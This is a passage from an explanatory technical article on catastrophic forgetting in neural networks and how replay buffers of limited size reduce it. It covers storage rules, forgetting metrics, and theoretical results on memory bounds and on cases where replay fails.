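# Catastrophic forgetting with limited replay buffers in models trained on many different environments

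## What catastrophic forgetting is and how a replay buffer works

Catastrophic forgetting is the tendency of a neural network to lose most of what it has learned once it trains on something else. A network that masters one video game and then trains for a long time on a second may end up playing the first about as badly as a beginner. Psychologists described the problem in the late 1980s, and it matters more now that developers train single models on many environments. An environment is a source of training data with its own inputs, rules and rewards, such as a game, a robot task or a suite of coding tests. The most widely used remedy is a replay buffer, a store of past training data that developers mix into later training. A buffer usually has a fixed size, so each new environment leaves less room for the others.

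### Why the order of the data matters

A neural network computes its output using a large set of numbers called weights. Training adjusts the weights by gradient descent. At each step, the training algorithm measures the network's error, or loss, on a small batch of examples, computes the direction of weight change that would increase the loss fastest (the gradient), and moves the weights slightly in the opposite direction.

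θ ← θ − η ∇L(θ)

Here θ stands for the weights, L for the loss on the batch and η for the step size. The batch represents the full training data faithfully only if it is a random sample of it, which is why trainers shuffle their data. *Replay in Deep Learning* (Hayes, Krishnan and colleagues, 2021) traces catastrophic forgetting to the assumption that batches are sampled this way, which statisticians call "independent and identically distributed". If all the data from environment A come first and all the data from environment B second, the loss during B contains no term for A, so each step changes the weights A depends on in whatever way lowers the loss on B.

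Catastrophic forgetting can occur in a model with only two weights. Suppose the model's output is w₁ + w₂ in environment A, where the right answer is 2, and w₁ in environment B, where the right answer is 0. Both weights start at zero. Gradient descent on A raises them equally and stops at (1, 1). Gradient descent on B then lowers w₁ to 0 and leaves w₂ at 1, since w₂ doesn't affect the output in B. The output in A is now 1 instead of 2. The weights (0, 2) give the right answer in both environments, and gradient descent on a mix of data from A and B reaches them.

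Full-size networks behave the same way. Van de Ven, Soures and Kudithipudi (2024), in *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting*, point out that a network that forgets its first task under sequential training can learn both tasks if they are interleaved, so the forgetting isn't caused by a lack of capacity. Training on all environments mixed together is called joint training, and it is the usual upper reference for sequential methods. Joint training takes a lot of computation, but companies often retrain a whole network from scratch on old and new data together because updating it on the new data alone works badly. Sometimes the old data are unavailable. For example, an agent that learns by acting may never encounter an earlier environment again.

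### The early findings

Hinton and colleagues guessed in 1986 that learning a new task would disturb old ones only mildly, because the many small weight changes would mostly cancel out in their effect on the old tasks. Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen tested this in 1989 with simple arithmetic, in experiments that *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks* (French, 1999) reviews in detail. They trained a small network on the 17 single-digit sums that include the number one until it got them all right, and then on the 17 that include the number two. Within one to five learning trials on the new sums, accuracy on the old ones fell from 100% to 20%. After five more trials it was 1%, and by the fifteenth the network answered none of the old sums correctly. It even made errors on 1 + 2 and 2 + 1, which belong to both sets.

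People forget more gradually. In a 1959 experiment by Barnes and Underwood, volunteers learned to pair nonsense syllables with adjectives, then learned new adjectives for the same syllables, and gradually forgot the first list. When McCloskey and Cohen gave a network a close equivalent of that task, it abruptly lost the first list. Ratcliff (1990), in *Connectionist models of recognition memory*, found the same rapid loss in networks that studied items one after another. The networks' ability to tell studied items from new ones also often declined as learning went on. Ratcliff tried several changes, including a network with some memory learned in advance, but none solved the problem.

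French attributed forgetting to the main strength of these networks, their single set of shared weights. Sharing weights lets a network generalise from one example to another, but it also lets learning a new example damage what the network learned from an old one. Some early remedies therefore reduced the overlap in internal activity between different inputs. This reduced forgetting, but it also made the networks worse at generalising and telling inputs apart. McRae and Hetherington found that when a network was first trained on a random sample from a highly regular domain, later learning in that domain caused no catastrophic interference, presumably because new items resembled what the network had already learned.

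In 1995 Anthony Robins studied rehearsal, in which the network retrains on some of the old items while it learns the new ones. He also proposed "pseudorehearsal" for cases where the old items are no longer available. This method feeds random patterns to the network before the new training begins and records its outputs. The network then rehearses those pairs while it learns the new items. Pseudorehearsal worked reasonably well on relatively simple problems.

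Rehearsal, like every later remedy, has to balance stability (keeping what the network knows) against plasticity (its ability to learn something new). Freezing the weights prevents forgetting, but the network can then learn nothing new. With no protection, it learns the newest task freely and forgets the oldest. Methods that reduce forgetting often slow new learning as well, as van de Ven and colleagues observe, and this trade-off appears in almost every experiment on the subject.

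Current remedies fall into roughly three groups. Replay mixes stored or regenerated old data into new training. Weight protection penalises changes to the weights that mattered most in earlier environments. Separation gives different environments different parts of the network, or adds new parts as environments arrive. Separation can eliminate forgetting if each environment has its own network, but nothing learned in one environment then helps in another, and the system must know which environment it is in. Hayes and colleagues judge replay the most effective of the three.

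### Learning from rewards

In reinforcement learning the network produces much of its own training data, whereas in image classification the data exist before training starts. A policy is the rule, usually a neural network, that turns what an agent observes into probabilities for each possible action. Reinforcement learning adjusts the policy to increase the total reward it collects. Later rewards usually count for somewhat less, so the quantity to maximise is Σ γᵗ rₜ, where rₜ is the reward at step t and γ is a number between 0 and 1. The data shift even within a single environment, because the policy reaches new situations as it improves.

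Off-policy methods can learn from data that a different or older policy collected, while on-policy methods need fresh data from the latest version of the policy. *ARROW* (Alyahya, Al Siyabi et al., 2026) takes this distinction as the starting point for its replay system. An off-policy learner can train directly on a game recorded last week. In on-policy learning, the current policy might have acted differently in that game, so the trainer must either correct for the mismatch or keep only the starting point, such as a game level or a written prompt, and let the current policy try it again.

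Distillation is another way to use old inputs. It trains one model, the student, to match the output probabilities of another, the teacher. Against forgetting, the teacher is often a saved copy of the same network from before the new training began. The usual measure of the mismatch is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between two probability distributions p and q:

KL(p‖q) = Σ p(x) ln [p(x) / q(x)]

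The divergence is zero when p and q agree everywhere, and it grows large when q gives little probability to something likely under p. If the teacher gives two actions probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 and the student gives 0.5 to each, the divergence from teacher to student is about 0.37. The divergence from student to teacher is about 0.51, so the direction matters. In on-policy distillation, the student produces its own text or actions, and the trainer then compares the teacher's probabilities with the student's for that output.

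### The replay buffer, step by step

Chaudhry, Rohrbach and colleagues (2019), in *On Tiny Episodic Memories in Continual Learning*, set out a very plain version of the procedure for a network that sees each new example only once. It repeats the following loop:

1. Take a batch of new examples from the current environment (ten, in their experiments).
2. Draw a batch of old examples at random from the buffer (also ten).
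3. Stack the two batches and take a single gradient step on the combined loss.
4. Apply the storage rule, which settles whether each new example enters the buffer and which old one makes way for it.
5. Add the new examples to a running count of everything seen so far, which some storage rules need.

In reinforcement learning the stored item is typically a transition (what the agent observed, what it did, what reward followed and what it observed next) or a longer stretch of play. The replay share, ρ, is the fraction of each batch that comes from the buffer, and the loss that training minimises is

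L = (1 − ρ) · L_new + ρ · L_replay

With ten examples of each kind, ρ is one half. In the two-weight model above, a single stored example from environment A would be enough to prevent forgetting, because its term in the loss keeps pulling the weights towards (0, 2) while B trains. In image experiments by Chaudhry and colleagues, replay lengthened training by only about a third on each of two benchmarks, compared with training on the new data alone.

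*LibContinual* (2025), a software library and survey of the field, identifies the imbalance between many new samples and a handful of stored ones as a critical problem for simple replay. Suppose a buffer holds 1,000 examples and each step draws ten. Each stored example is then used about once every 100 steps, or 100 times in 10,000 steps, whereas a new example is used only once. The network may memorise the stored examples without retaining the skill they represent. However, van de Ven and colleagues note that keeping a skill generally takes less training than acquiring it, which helps explain why fairly small amounts of replay can be enough.

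### Which data to keep

The storage rule matters most when environments arrive in sequence. The simplest rule is first in, first out (FIFO), where each new item replaces the oldest. In a buffer with B slots, the first B items from a new environment replace everything stored earlier.

FIFO is nonetheless a common choice in reinforcement learning. In preliminary experiments, *When Does Non-Uniform Replay Matter in Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) compared it with rules that discard data according to estimated value or novelty, and none did better. A plausible reason is that recent data come from a policy close to the current one and so are more relevant to its mistakes. Once the environment changes, favoring recent data becomes a disadvantage, because the oldest data are then the only record of the earlier environment.

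Reservoir sampling, which Jeffrey Vitter described in 1985, keeps a uniform random sample of everything seen so far, even when the length of the stream is unknown. The first B items fill the buffer. For each later item t, the trainer draws a random whole number from 1 to t. If the number is B or less, the new item overwrites the slot with that number; otherwise the trainer discards the item. Item t therefore enters the buffer with probability B/t.

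We can show by induction that the sample stays uniform. Suppose that after t items, each is in the buffer with probability B/t. Item t + 1 enters with probability B/(t + 1) and, if it enters, replaces any given stored item with probability 1/B. Each stored item is therefore lost with probability 1/(t + 1) and survives with probability t/(t + 1). The probability that an earlier item is in the buffer is now (B/t) × t/(t + 1) = B/(t + 1), the same as for item t + 1. Alyahya and colleagues get an equivalent result by giving each chunk of experience a random key and keeping the chunks with the highest keys.

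A replay buffer with 1,000 slots might receive 900,000, 90,000 and 10,000 items from three environments in turn. One option is to divide the slots equally, which gives each environment about 333.

| Items left at the end | First environment (900,000) | Second environment (90,000) | Third environment (10,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FIFO | 0 | 0 | 1,000 |
| Reservoir sampling | about 900 | about 90 | about 10 |
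| Equal split | 333 | 333 | 333 |

A reservoir preserves the proportions of the stream, which is useful if they reflect what matters but not if they only reflect which environment ran longest. When training moves on to a fourth environment with ten replayed examples in every batch, the third environment initially contributes an example to roughly one batch in ten under reservoir sampling, compared with more than three examples per batch under an equal split. Chance will also often leave the third environment with seven or thirteen items, and an environment that supplied only 1,000 of the million items would have more than a one-in-three chance of having none in the buffer. Chaudhry and colleagues found that as tasks accumulated and the memory stayed tiny, reservoir sampling often evicted every example of some earlier image classes.

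An equal split guards against that, but it samples the largest environment more thinly, with 333 items representing 900,000. It also needs an environment label for each item, which FIFO and plain reservoir sampling do not. *Beyond Class Marginals* (2026) treats reservoir sampling as the standard rule for networks that see each example once, and lists variants that favour balanced shares for each class. Rolnick, Ahuja and colleagues also used reservoir sampling in reinforcement learning once their buffer was full (*Experience Replay for Continual Learning*, 2018).

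A storage rule cannot add slots to the buffer. *SLE-FNO* (2026), a paper on networks that simulate physical systems, points out that a fixed memory must hold fewer samples per task as the number of tasks grows. An equal split of 1,000 slots gives each environment 100 items if there are ten environments, but only ten items if there are a hundred. The trainer separately chooses how to draw items from the buffer. Sampling some items more often changes how much the model trains on each one, but it cannot recover items that the storage rule has discarded.

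### How to measure forgetting

Scores from different environments are rarely in the same units, so the first step is often to put them on a common scale. Alyahya and colleagues subtract the score of a random agent and divide by the gap between that agent and one that trained on the environment alone:

normalised score = (score − random score) / (single-environment score − random score)

If random play earns 200 points in a game and a specialist earns 2,200, an agent with 1,200 points has a normalised score of 0.5.

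Let a(i, j) be the score in environment j just after training on environment i, with T environments in all. The forgetting score of environment j is its score just after its own training minus its score at the end, and the final average is the mean of all the scores at the end:

forgetting of j = a(j, j) − a(T, j)

final average = [a(T, 1) + a(T, 2) + … + a(T, T)] / T

The table below gives invented scores for four models trained on three environments in order. Each cell gives the score just after training on that environment, then the score after training on all three.

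| Model | First environment | Second environment | Third environment | Mean forgetting | Final average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No replay | 0.90 → 0.20 | 0.85 → 0.50 | 0.80 → 0.80 | 0.35 | 0.50 |
| With replay | 0.85 → 0.75 | 0.80 → 0.75 | 0.70 → 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.73 |
| Rigid after the first | 0.90 → 0.90 | 0.05 → 0.05 | 0.05 → 0.05 | 0.00 | 0.33 |
| Never learned | 0.05 → 0.05 | 0.05 → 0.05 | 0.05 → 0.05 | 0.00 | 0.05 |

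A model that never learns anything has a perfect forgetting score, as does one that stops learning after the first environment, so the final average is needed to identify these failures. However, the final average can hide whether a model failed to learn or failed to retain what it learned. For example, a model with 0% on its first task and 100% on its second has the same average as a model with those scores reversed. The scores just after training distinguish the two failures because they measure plasticity directly. These scores are slightly lower in the replay row than in the row above it, as usually happens when part of each batch is given to old data.

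Alyahya and colleagues trained a widely used type of off-policy agent on six Atari games in sequence with a small buffer. The agent showed little forgetting, but its raw scores were close to those of random play, so it had almost nothing to forget.

Papers also calculate forgetting scores differently. The last environment always has a forgetting score of zero, because no training follows it. Alyahya and colleagues include that zero in the mean, but Chaudhry and colleagues leave it out, which would raise the figure for the first model in the table from 0.35 to 0.53. Chaudhry and colleagues also subtract the final score from the best earlier score, whenever it occurred. If the replay model's score in the first environment had risen from 0.85 to 0.90 during training on the second, its forgetting there would be 0.15 by their formula and 0.10 by the simpler one. The simpler formula can give a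 negative value, which means that later training improved an earlier skill.

These figures don't measure how quickly a network can relearn a lost skill. Hetherington and Seidenberg measured this and found that networks that seemed to have forgotten everything could often relearn it very quickly. French cautions that later work found cases of deeper forgetting, in which the earlier learning did not speed up relearning.

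## What theory says about forgetting and the size of the memory

A forgetting score shows how much a model has lost, but not why it lost it or how much stored data would have prevented the loss. Theorists have studied both questions, mostly in models much simpler than the networks developers train. Many of their results assume a linear model, random Gaussian inputs or known task boundaries, which limits what they imply for deep networks.

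### How a step on one environment damages another

Let g_new be the gradient of the loss on a new environment and g_old the gradient of the loss on an old one, both at the model's current weights. A training step of size η on the new environment moves the weights by −η g_new. If the step is small, the old loss changes by roughly its slope times that movement:

change in L_old ≈ −η (g_old · g_new)

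The dot product multiplies the two gradients weight by weight and adds up the results. If the sum is positive, training on the new environment also lowers the loss on the old one. If it is negative, training on the new environment raises the old loss, which is called interference.

The approximation leaves out the curvature of the loss, which matters most when training switches from one environment to the next. If the model has fully learned the old environment, g_old is zero, so the dot product is zero too and the first step raises the old loss only through curvature. In the two-weight model from the previous section, with squared error as the loss and a step size of 0.1, training on A stops at the weights (1, 1), where the loss on A is zero. One step on B moves the weights to (0.8, 1) and raises the loss on A to 0.04. The gradients are now (−0.4, −0.4) for A and (1.6, 0) for B, and their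 dot product is −0.64. The formula predicts that the next step will raise the loss on A by 0.064, but the actual rise is about 0.09 because of curvature.

Replay changes the direction of the step. With a replay share ρ and a gradient g_buf from the stored examples, the formula becomes

change in L_old ≈ −η [(1 − ρ) (g_old · g_new) + ρ (g_old · g_buf)]

If the stored examples represent the old environment well, g_buf is close to g_old. Their dot product is then close to the squared length of g_old, which cannot be negative, so replay pushes the old loss back down. If the buffer holds only a few unrepresentative examples, g_buf can point in a different direction from g_old, or even against it, and replay may not reduce the old loss.

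Another approach is to forbid harmful steps. Gradient Episodic Memory (GEM), which Lopez-Paz and Ranzato introduced in 2017, permits only steps whose gradient has a dot product of zero or more with the gradients of the stored data. GEM replaces any gradient that breaks this condition with the nearest one that satisfies it. At the weights (0.8, 1) in the example, the nearest permitted gradient is (0.8, −0.8). The step lowers the first weight and raises the second by the same amount, so the output in A doesn't change and B improves at half the speed.

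*Rehearsal Revealed* (2021) points out that GEM's condition ignores curvature, so it is exact only where the loss surface is linear. *Theoretical Foundations of Continual Learning via Drift-Plus-Penalty* (Shah, Arya and colleagues, 2026) adds that GEM discards part of the new gradient, which can slow new learning a lot when tasks differ greatly. GEM also checks each step separately, so it does not control how small losses add up over a long run. Most large networks train with optimisers such as Adam, which scale the step separately for each weight, so for them the plain dot product is only a rough guide.

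### Conflict, capacity and sampling error

In the two-weight model, one set of weights suits both environments, and interference comes only from the order of training. Forgetting can also come from conflict, where no single set of weights in a small model suits both environments, and from sampling error, where the stored examples misrepresent the environment they came from.

A model with one parameter θ shows what conflict does. Suppose the best value for the old environment is +1 and the best value for the new one is −1, with losses (θ − 1)² and (θ + 1)². Without replay, training on the new environment takes θ to −1. With a replay share ρ, training minimises

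(1 − ρ)(θ + 1)² + ρ(θ − 1)²

Setting the derivative to zero gives θ = 2ρ − 1. The old loss is then 4(1 − ρ)² and the new loss is 4ρ².

| Replay share | Final θ | Loss on old environment | Loss on new environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | 4 | 0 |
| 0.1 | −0.8 | 3.24 | 0.04 |
| 0.25 | −0.5 | 2.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The size of the buffer doesn't appear in these formulas. Even if the trainer kept every old example, replay could only produce a compromise between the two environments. To remove the conflict, the model needs an input that identifies the environment and a spare weight to use it. Suppose the model receives an extra input c, which is +1 in the old environment and −1 in the new one, and has a second weight φ, so that its output is θ + φc. The weights θ = 0 and φ = 1 suit both environments, and training with replay can reach them. A larger network doesn't help if two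 environments present identical inputs but reward different answers.

Games and coding tests usually look different enough for a network to tell them apart, so the practical question is whether it has enough capacity for all of them. In *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026), a transformer with only two million weights had enough capacity for four small algorithmic tasks, and replay eliminated its forgetting.

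A model with spare capacity still forgets if old data never enter training. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) analyses a model whose output is a mixture of an old behaviour, with weight β, and a new one. Standard fine-tuning on new data alone drives β to zero, even though the model can represent both behaviours. Adding old samples to the training data prevents this, but mixing the old behaviour into the model's side of the loss does not. If old samples make up a share ρ of the data, the loss is lowest when β = ρ, because the mixture then matches the data. A model trained with 10% old data would therefore show the old behaviour 10% of the time, unless something in the input indicates which behaviour is appropriate.

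The last column of the table above shows the usual drawback of replay, a worse fit to the new environment. He, Bai and Yang (2026), in *Understanding the Role of Rehearsal Scale in Continual Learning*, found a similar effect in deep networks. They trained a network on 20 groups of classes in turn from Tiny-ImageNet, a data set of small photographs. Just after training on the last group, the error on that group was 1.01 with no buffer and 1.27 with the largest buffer. On CIFAR-100, another image data set, they increased the amount of replay fivefold for seven established methods. Accuracy on the newest classes fell for five of the methods, in one case from 73% to 61%, and rose for the other two.

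The formulas in the same paper are less reliable. For a model with fewer weights than training examples, the formula for forgetting gives the same value regardless of how many old examples the buffer holds. That can't be right for replay, because even in the one-parameter model the final θ depends on the share of old data.

Sampling error does depend on the size of the buffer. Suppose B slots are split equally among E environments, so that each has B/E stored examples. Suppose also that each example reveals the best parameter value for its environment plus random noise with variance σ². The average of n such examples has an expected squared error of σ²/n, so the error for each environment is

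σ² / (B/E) = σ²E/B

With 1,000 slots and σ² = 1, the error is 0.01 for ten environments and 0.1 for a hundred. It grows tenfold because each environment has a tenth as many examples.

This formula probably overestimates the error for a real network, whose weights retain much of what it learned from the full data, so it doesn't have to relearn old environments from the buffer alone. If several environments share the same best value, their stored examples can also be pooled, and the error falls towards σ²/B. But the formula ignores the risk that a network memorises examples it sees thousands of times, which image-classification experiments have measured directly.

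Shah and colleagues describe all three problems in one formulation. They divide a memory of M samples equally among T tasks. For each new task, the ideal learner minimises the new loss while keeping the loss on every earlier task's stored samples within a tolerance of the best achievable. Whether any weights satisfy these limits depends on how similar the tasks are, how much capacity the model has and how well the stored samples represent their tasks. For example, if the one-parameter model had already learned two environments whose best values of θ are +1 and −1, no θ would keep both losses below 1, so no tolerance below 1 could be met.

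Their practical method keeps a running total of forgetting beyond a chosen tolerance, and gives old tasks more weight in the loss as the total grows. Raising a parameter V gives the new task more priority. The bound on the shortfall on new tasks then shrinks in proportion to 1/V, while the bound on forgetting grows in proportion to V. The bounds also get worse as the tasks' losses differ more. The method measures forgetting only on stored samples, so it can miss forgetting in parts of an old environment that the buffer doesn't cover.

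### How much memory the tasks require

According to the formula σ²E/B, the buffer must grow in proportion to the number of environments to keep the error constant. Chen, Papadimitriou and Peng (2022), in *Memory Bounds for Continual Learning*, prove a similar result in a much more general setting. Their learner meets k classification tasks in sequence. It can draw unlimited examples from the current task but can carry only a limited number of bits to the next. At the end, it must have an error of at most ε on every task. A single rule from a known family fits all the tasks, so they don't conflict. The family's complexity is its VC dimension d, roughly the largest number of points its rules can label in every possible way, and each data point takes b bits to store.

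Chen and colleagues show that there are families of rules for which any learner that sees the tasks once needs memory of at least the order of

k · d · b / ε bits

Learning one such task takes on the order of d/ε examples, and each example takes up b bits. The bound is therefore about the memory needed to store a training set for every task. Going from 10 tasks to 100 multiplies the bound by ten, and halving the permitted error doubles it.

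The proof uses a sequence of tasks in which the learner cannot predict which old data it will need. In a simplified version, each early task shows the learner d points, all labelled 1. The last task then returns to one of the early tasks and labels many other points from that task 0. The final predictor must label both sets correctly. A learner that stored the original points from every early task can do this, but its memory grows with k × d, where k is the number of tasks. A learner that stored much less has probably lost the points it needs. It must then store the new points labelled 0 instead, which takes just as much memory in this construction.

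The requirement falls sharply if the learner can go through the whole sequence several times. With c passes, Chen and colleagues give an algorithm that needs about

(k/ε)^(2/c) · d · b bits

apart from logarithmic factors. With 100 tasks and a permitted error of 1%, k/ε is 10,000. The memory needed for a single pass is then around 10,000 times d × b, compared with 100 times for four passes and ten times for eight. The algorithm trains several simple predictors, gives more weight to examples they get wrong and combines their answers. This saving is available only to learners whose final predictor can lie outside the original family of rules. Learners that must stay inside the family still need roughly kdb/(c³ε) bits, so extra passes help them much more slowly. Chen and colleagues place deep networks in the more flexible group.

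A trainer who can return to a simulator or a set of coding tests is like a learner with several passes, while a robot that will never see the same building again has only one. Where old environments remain available, revisiting them may therefore reduce forgetting more than enlarging the buffer would.

The lower bound covers everything the learner carries forward, including the network's weights, so it doesn't imply that a replay buffer must grow in proportion to the number of environments. A large network with ten billion 16-bit weights holds 160 billion bits, which could be enough memory for many tasks. The bound also concerns the hardest families of rules, and real environments may share more structure. But it does rule out any general method that keeps memory constant for every possible sequence of tasks when each task is seen only once.

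Knoblauch, Husain and Diethe (2020), in *Optimal Continual Learning has Perfect Memory and is NP-hard*, study what a learner needs to never forget. They give each task a test, such as an average loss below a threshold. A learner is optimal if, for any sequence of tasks, its weights always pass the tests for all tasks so far. Under mild conditions, finding such weights is NP-hard, so no known algorithm can do it efficiently in every case. Knoblauch and colleagues also prove that an optimal learner needs what they call perfect memory.

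Suppose a model has one weight, and any value from 0 to 3 solves the first task and any value from 1 to 5 solves the second, so values from 1 to 3 solve both. If the learner stored only its current weight, say 2, and a third task required a value from 2.5 to 4, it would have no information about whether 2.5 also solved the earlier tasks. If it had stored the range from 1 to 3, it could safely move to 2.7. Perfect memory therefore requires enough information to determine which weights still solve every earlier task, in as much detail as a future task might need, but it doesn't require all the data. Two numbers are enough for one weight, but with millions of weights, the set of solutions may be so complicated that stored examples are the most practical way to describe it.

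Sanati, Lee and colleagues (2025) reach a related conclusion in *Forgetting is Everywhere*. They instead define forgetting as a loss of consistency in a learner's predictions, and prove that exact Bayesian updating, which revises a full probability distribution over possible models, does not forget. In the sampling-error example above, such a learner could keep an average and a count for each environment and would need no stored examples. Deep networks have no equally compact exact summary. Under this definition, unlike with a forgetting score, a learner can perform worse in an old environment without forgetting. For instance, a Bayesian learner that assumed one θ governed both environments in the conflict example would settle near 0 after equal amounts of data from each.

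Knoblauch and colleagues argue that the need for perfect memory explains why replay usually beats methods that only protect important weights. This is plausible, since a single importance value per weight is a crude summary of earlier tasks. But their theorem is about learners that succeed on every sequence of tasks, so it doesn't rank methods that succeed on most sequences.

### What the generalisation bounds cover

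Other work bounds how far a model's performance on its training data can differ from its performance on new data. In Wen, Gong and colleagues (2025), *Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds of Replay-based Continual Learning*, the model trains on n examples of the current task and S stored examples of earlier ones. The main bound on the gap between training loss and expected loss over all tasks is the average, over possible buffers, of

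√(2vI / (S + n))

Here v limits how much the loss can vary, and I is the mutual information between the final weights and the training data, a measure of how much the weights reveal about the particular examples used. If the mutual information stayed the same, the gap would shrink in proportion to 1/√(S + n). In practice, the mutual information usually grows with the buffer.

Wen and colleagues also prove that the bound is tightest when the buffer contains a single example, and they take this as support for small buffers. This doesn't follow, because a model can completely forget an old task and still have a small gap between its performance on stored and new examples. If it guesses at random, it does equally badly on both, so the gap is close to zero.

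Their argument also treats the training loss as an unbiased estimate of the average loss over all tasks, but the estimate is generally biased when the buffer is small. With ten tasks, 1,000 examples from the current task and ten stored examples, the nine old tasks together get about 1% of the weight in the training loss but 90% in the average over tasks.

Gong, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Drift and Dependence*, avoid that imbalance by giving each task equal weight in the loss, however few examples represent it. They separate two sources of the gap. The first, drift, arises because a few stored examples represent a whole environment. Even if those examples are a fair random sample, the network's internal features adapt to them and so describe them better than the rest of the environment. Drift is zero at the input and grows in deeper layers. The second, dependence, builds up when training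 reuses the same examples many times, and it exists even at the input. Gong and colleagues allow the tasks to differ in any way but assume that data from different tasks are independent. They don't claim that their bound is numerically tighter than earlier ones. It too concerns a gap, so it doesn't show whether the model can fit all the tasks.

Peng, Tadipatri and colleagues (2026), in *Recovery Guarantees for Continual Learning of Dependent Tasks*, bound the error itself. They assume that one unknown function f* gives the right answer in every task, apart from random noise, and that each task's inputs are a fixed transformation of earlier inputs, such as rotated versions of the same images. If the trainer weights the tasks suitably, the error in estimating f* shrinks in inverse proportion to the total number of available examples. Stored examples from a hundred environments then all contribute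 to one estimate, so the tenfold increase in sampling error described above need not occur.

Weighting all tasks equally gives just as good a bound if the buffer keeps a constant fraction of each task's data, which a buffer of fixed size can't do as tasks accumulate. The result also assumes that all tasks share one function, so they can't conflict. It therefore suits a robot that sees the same objects from new angles much better than a model that learns both chess and web programming.

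### When replay fails or does harm

Replay can make forgetting worse even when the tasks are compatible and the data contain no noise. Mahdaviyeh, Lucas and colleagues (2025), in *Replay Can Provably Increase Forgetting*, prove this for linear models with more weights than examples in each task. Training such a model to completion moves the weights by the smallest amount that fits the current data exactly.

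Replay can move an error from one old example to another. Suppose a model has three weights, all starting at zero, and its output is the sum of each input times its weight. The earlier tasks contain example P, with input (1, 0, 0), and example Q, with input (1, 1, 1). The right answer to both is 0, which the model already gives. A new task then requires the answer −1 for the input (0, 1, 0). Without replay, the smallest change that works gives the weights (0, −1, 0). P remains correct, but the answer to Q is now −1. If the trainer replays Q, the smallest change that fits both Q and the new task gives the weights (½, −1, ½). Q is now correct, but the answer to P is ½.

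This becomes harmful if P is common and Q is rare. Suppose P appears in all 100 earlier tasks and Q in only one. Forgetting, measured as the average squared error over those tasks, is 0.01 without replay and rises to 0.25 when the trainer replays only Q. Replaying both P and Q leads to the weights (0, −1, 1), which make no errors.

Mahdaviyeh and colleagues also prove that, for some pairs of tasks, replaying even randomly chosen examples increases forgetting on average. This can happen even when the number of replayed examples grows in proportion to the number of inputs. Replay does not increase forgetting if the model would have forgotten nothing without it. For two tasks in this setting, it also does not increase forgetting on average if the directions in weight space that one task leaves undetermined are at least 45 degrees from those that the other leaves undetermined. The harmful cases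 involve tasks that are close to each other, where one might have expected replay to be easiest.

They then tested small networks on images of handwritten digits. In one experiment, a network learned to distinguish 0 from 6 and then 1 from 7. Replaying two examples increased forgetting, and replay helped only with four or more. When the first task was 0 against 1 and the second was 6 against 7, replay helped throughout. In another experiment, the second task used the same digits rotated by 45 degrees. Replaying one image of a 4 reduced forgetting by about three percentage points, while one image of a 5 made almost no difference on average.

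The proofs don't imply that replay usually harms deep networks, because they cover linear models trained until they fit the data exactly, with few stored examples. The digit experiments used small networks, and harm appeared only when very few examples were replayed. Chaudhry and colleagues found that even one stored example per class usually improves results in larger image experiments. The risk of harm is greatest when only a few of an environment's examples remain in the buffer.

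The timing of replay matters too. Trainers usually mix old and new data in the same batches, which Deng, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking the Power of Rehearsal in Continual Learning*, call concurrent rehearsal. They compare it with sequential rehearsal, where the model first learns the new task and then trains on each old task's stored data in turn. For two tasks in a linear model, concurrent rehearsal causes more forgetting exactly when

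(ξ₁‖w₁ − w₂‖² + ξ₂σ²) / ‖w₁‖² > 1

Here w₁ and w₂ are the true weights for the two tasks, σ² is the noise in the data, and ξ₁ and ξ₂ are positive constants that depend on the numbers of weights, examples and memory slots. Concurrent rehearsal is therefore better for similar tasks with little noise, and sequential rehearsal is better for very different tasks.

One reason is that fitting conflicting data all at once can require extreme weights. Suppose a two-weight model must output 1 for the input (1, 0) from an old task and −1 for the input (1, 0.1) from a new one. The only weights that fit both are (1, −20), which would produce extreme outputs for many other inputs. Training first on the new example and then on the old one ends near (1, −0.1), which gets the new example wrong but keeps the weights moderate.

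Deng and colleagues turned the idea into a hybrid method for deep networks, which replays the least similar old task after the new one and mixes in the rest as usual. They tested it on sequences of image-classification tasks with a ResNet-18, a medium-sized image network. The gains were modest with five tasks and larger with 20:

| Test | Accuracy, concurrent | Accuracy, hybrid | Forgetting, concurrent | Forgetting, hybrid |
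|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 5 tasks | 86.2% | 87.3% | 9.7 | 8.3 |
| CIFAR-100, 5 tasks | 68.4% | 69.9% | 14.6 | 11.3 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, 5 tasks | 61.1% | 63.3% | 13.3 | 9.6 |
| CIFAR-100, 20 tasks | 68.0% | 72.3% | 13.9 | not shown |
| Tiny-ImageNet, 20 tasks | 62.9% | 66.5% | 15.1 | not shown |

Corrupting some of the images or labels to make tasks less alike increased the advantage, as the theory predicts. The theory assumes Gaussian inputs, more weights than current and stored examples combined, known task boundaries, and stored examples that the model has never trained on, whereas real buffers mostly hold examples it has already seen. Sequential rehearsal is also risky when capacity is short. In the one-parameter example, training fully on the old data at the end would move θ to +1 and erase the new skill.

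Forgetting can occur even when the memory holds all past data. *Provable Effects of Data Replay in Continual Learning* (Ding, Xu and Ji, 2026) analyses a network that trains on the data from every task so far whenever a new task arrives. Each input has one part that contains a useful feature and another that contains only noise. The network can reduce its training loss by learning the feature or by memorising the noise in individual examples, but only the feature helps on new data. If later tasks add too much noise compared with the signal that supports an earlier task, the network can go from classifying new examples from that task almost perfectly to guessing.

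A task that the network failed to learn at first can also become learnable later if other tasks share its feature. In their analysis, a task's contribution to an earlier or later one depends on the overlap between their features and on the cube of the contributing task's signal strength. Tasks that arrive early contribute more because the network trains on them in more stages, so Ding and colleagues suggest starting with the tasks that have the strongest signals.

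The proof requires a network with one hidden layer, an unusual cubic activation function and far fewer examples than input values per example. Large image data sets often break the last condition. For example, CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images with 3,072 values each, and memorising noise is much harder with that many examples. Ding and colleagues tested their predictions only on synthetic data, so it is unclear how often full replay fails for this reason in larger networks.

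## Image-classification experiments on how much to store and which examples

Theory links forgetting to how many examples are stored per environment and how well they represent it, but rarely gives usable numbers for a deep network. Researchers have measured these effects most carefully in image classification.

### How the experiments work

Experimenters usually split one image data set into a sequence of tasks. For example, they divide MNIST (60,000 training images of handwritten digits) or CIFAR-10 (50,000 small training photographs of ten kinds of animal and vehicle) into five tasks of two classes each. The network trains on each task in turn while the buffer supplies examples from earlier tasks, and the experimenter then measures its accuracy on test images from every task. To study buffer size, the experimenter repeats the run, changing only the number of examples the buffer can hold.

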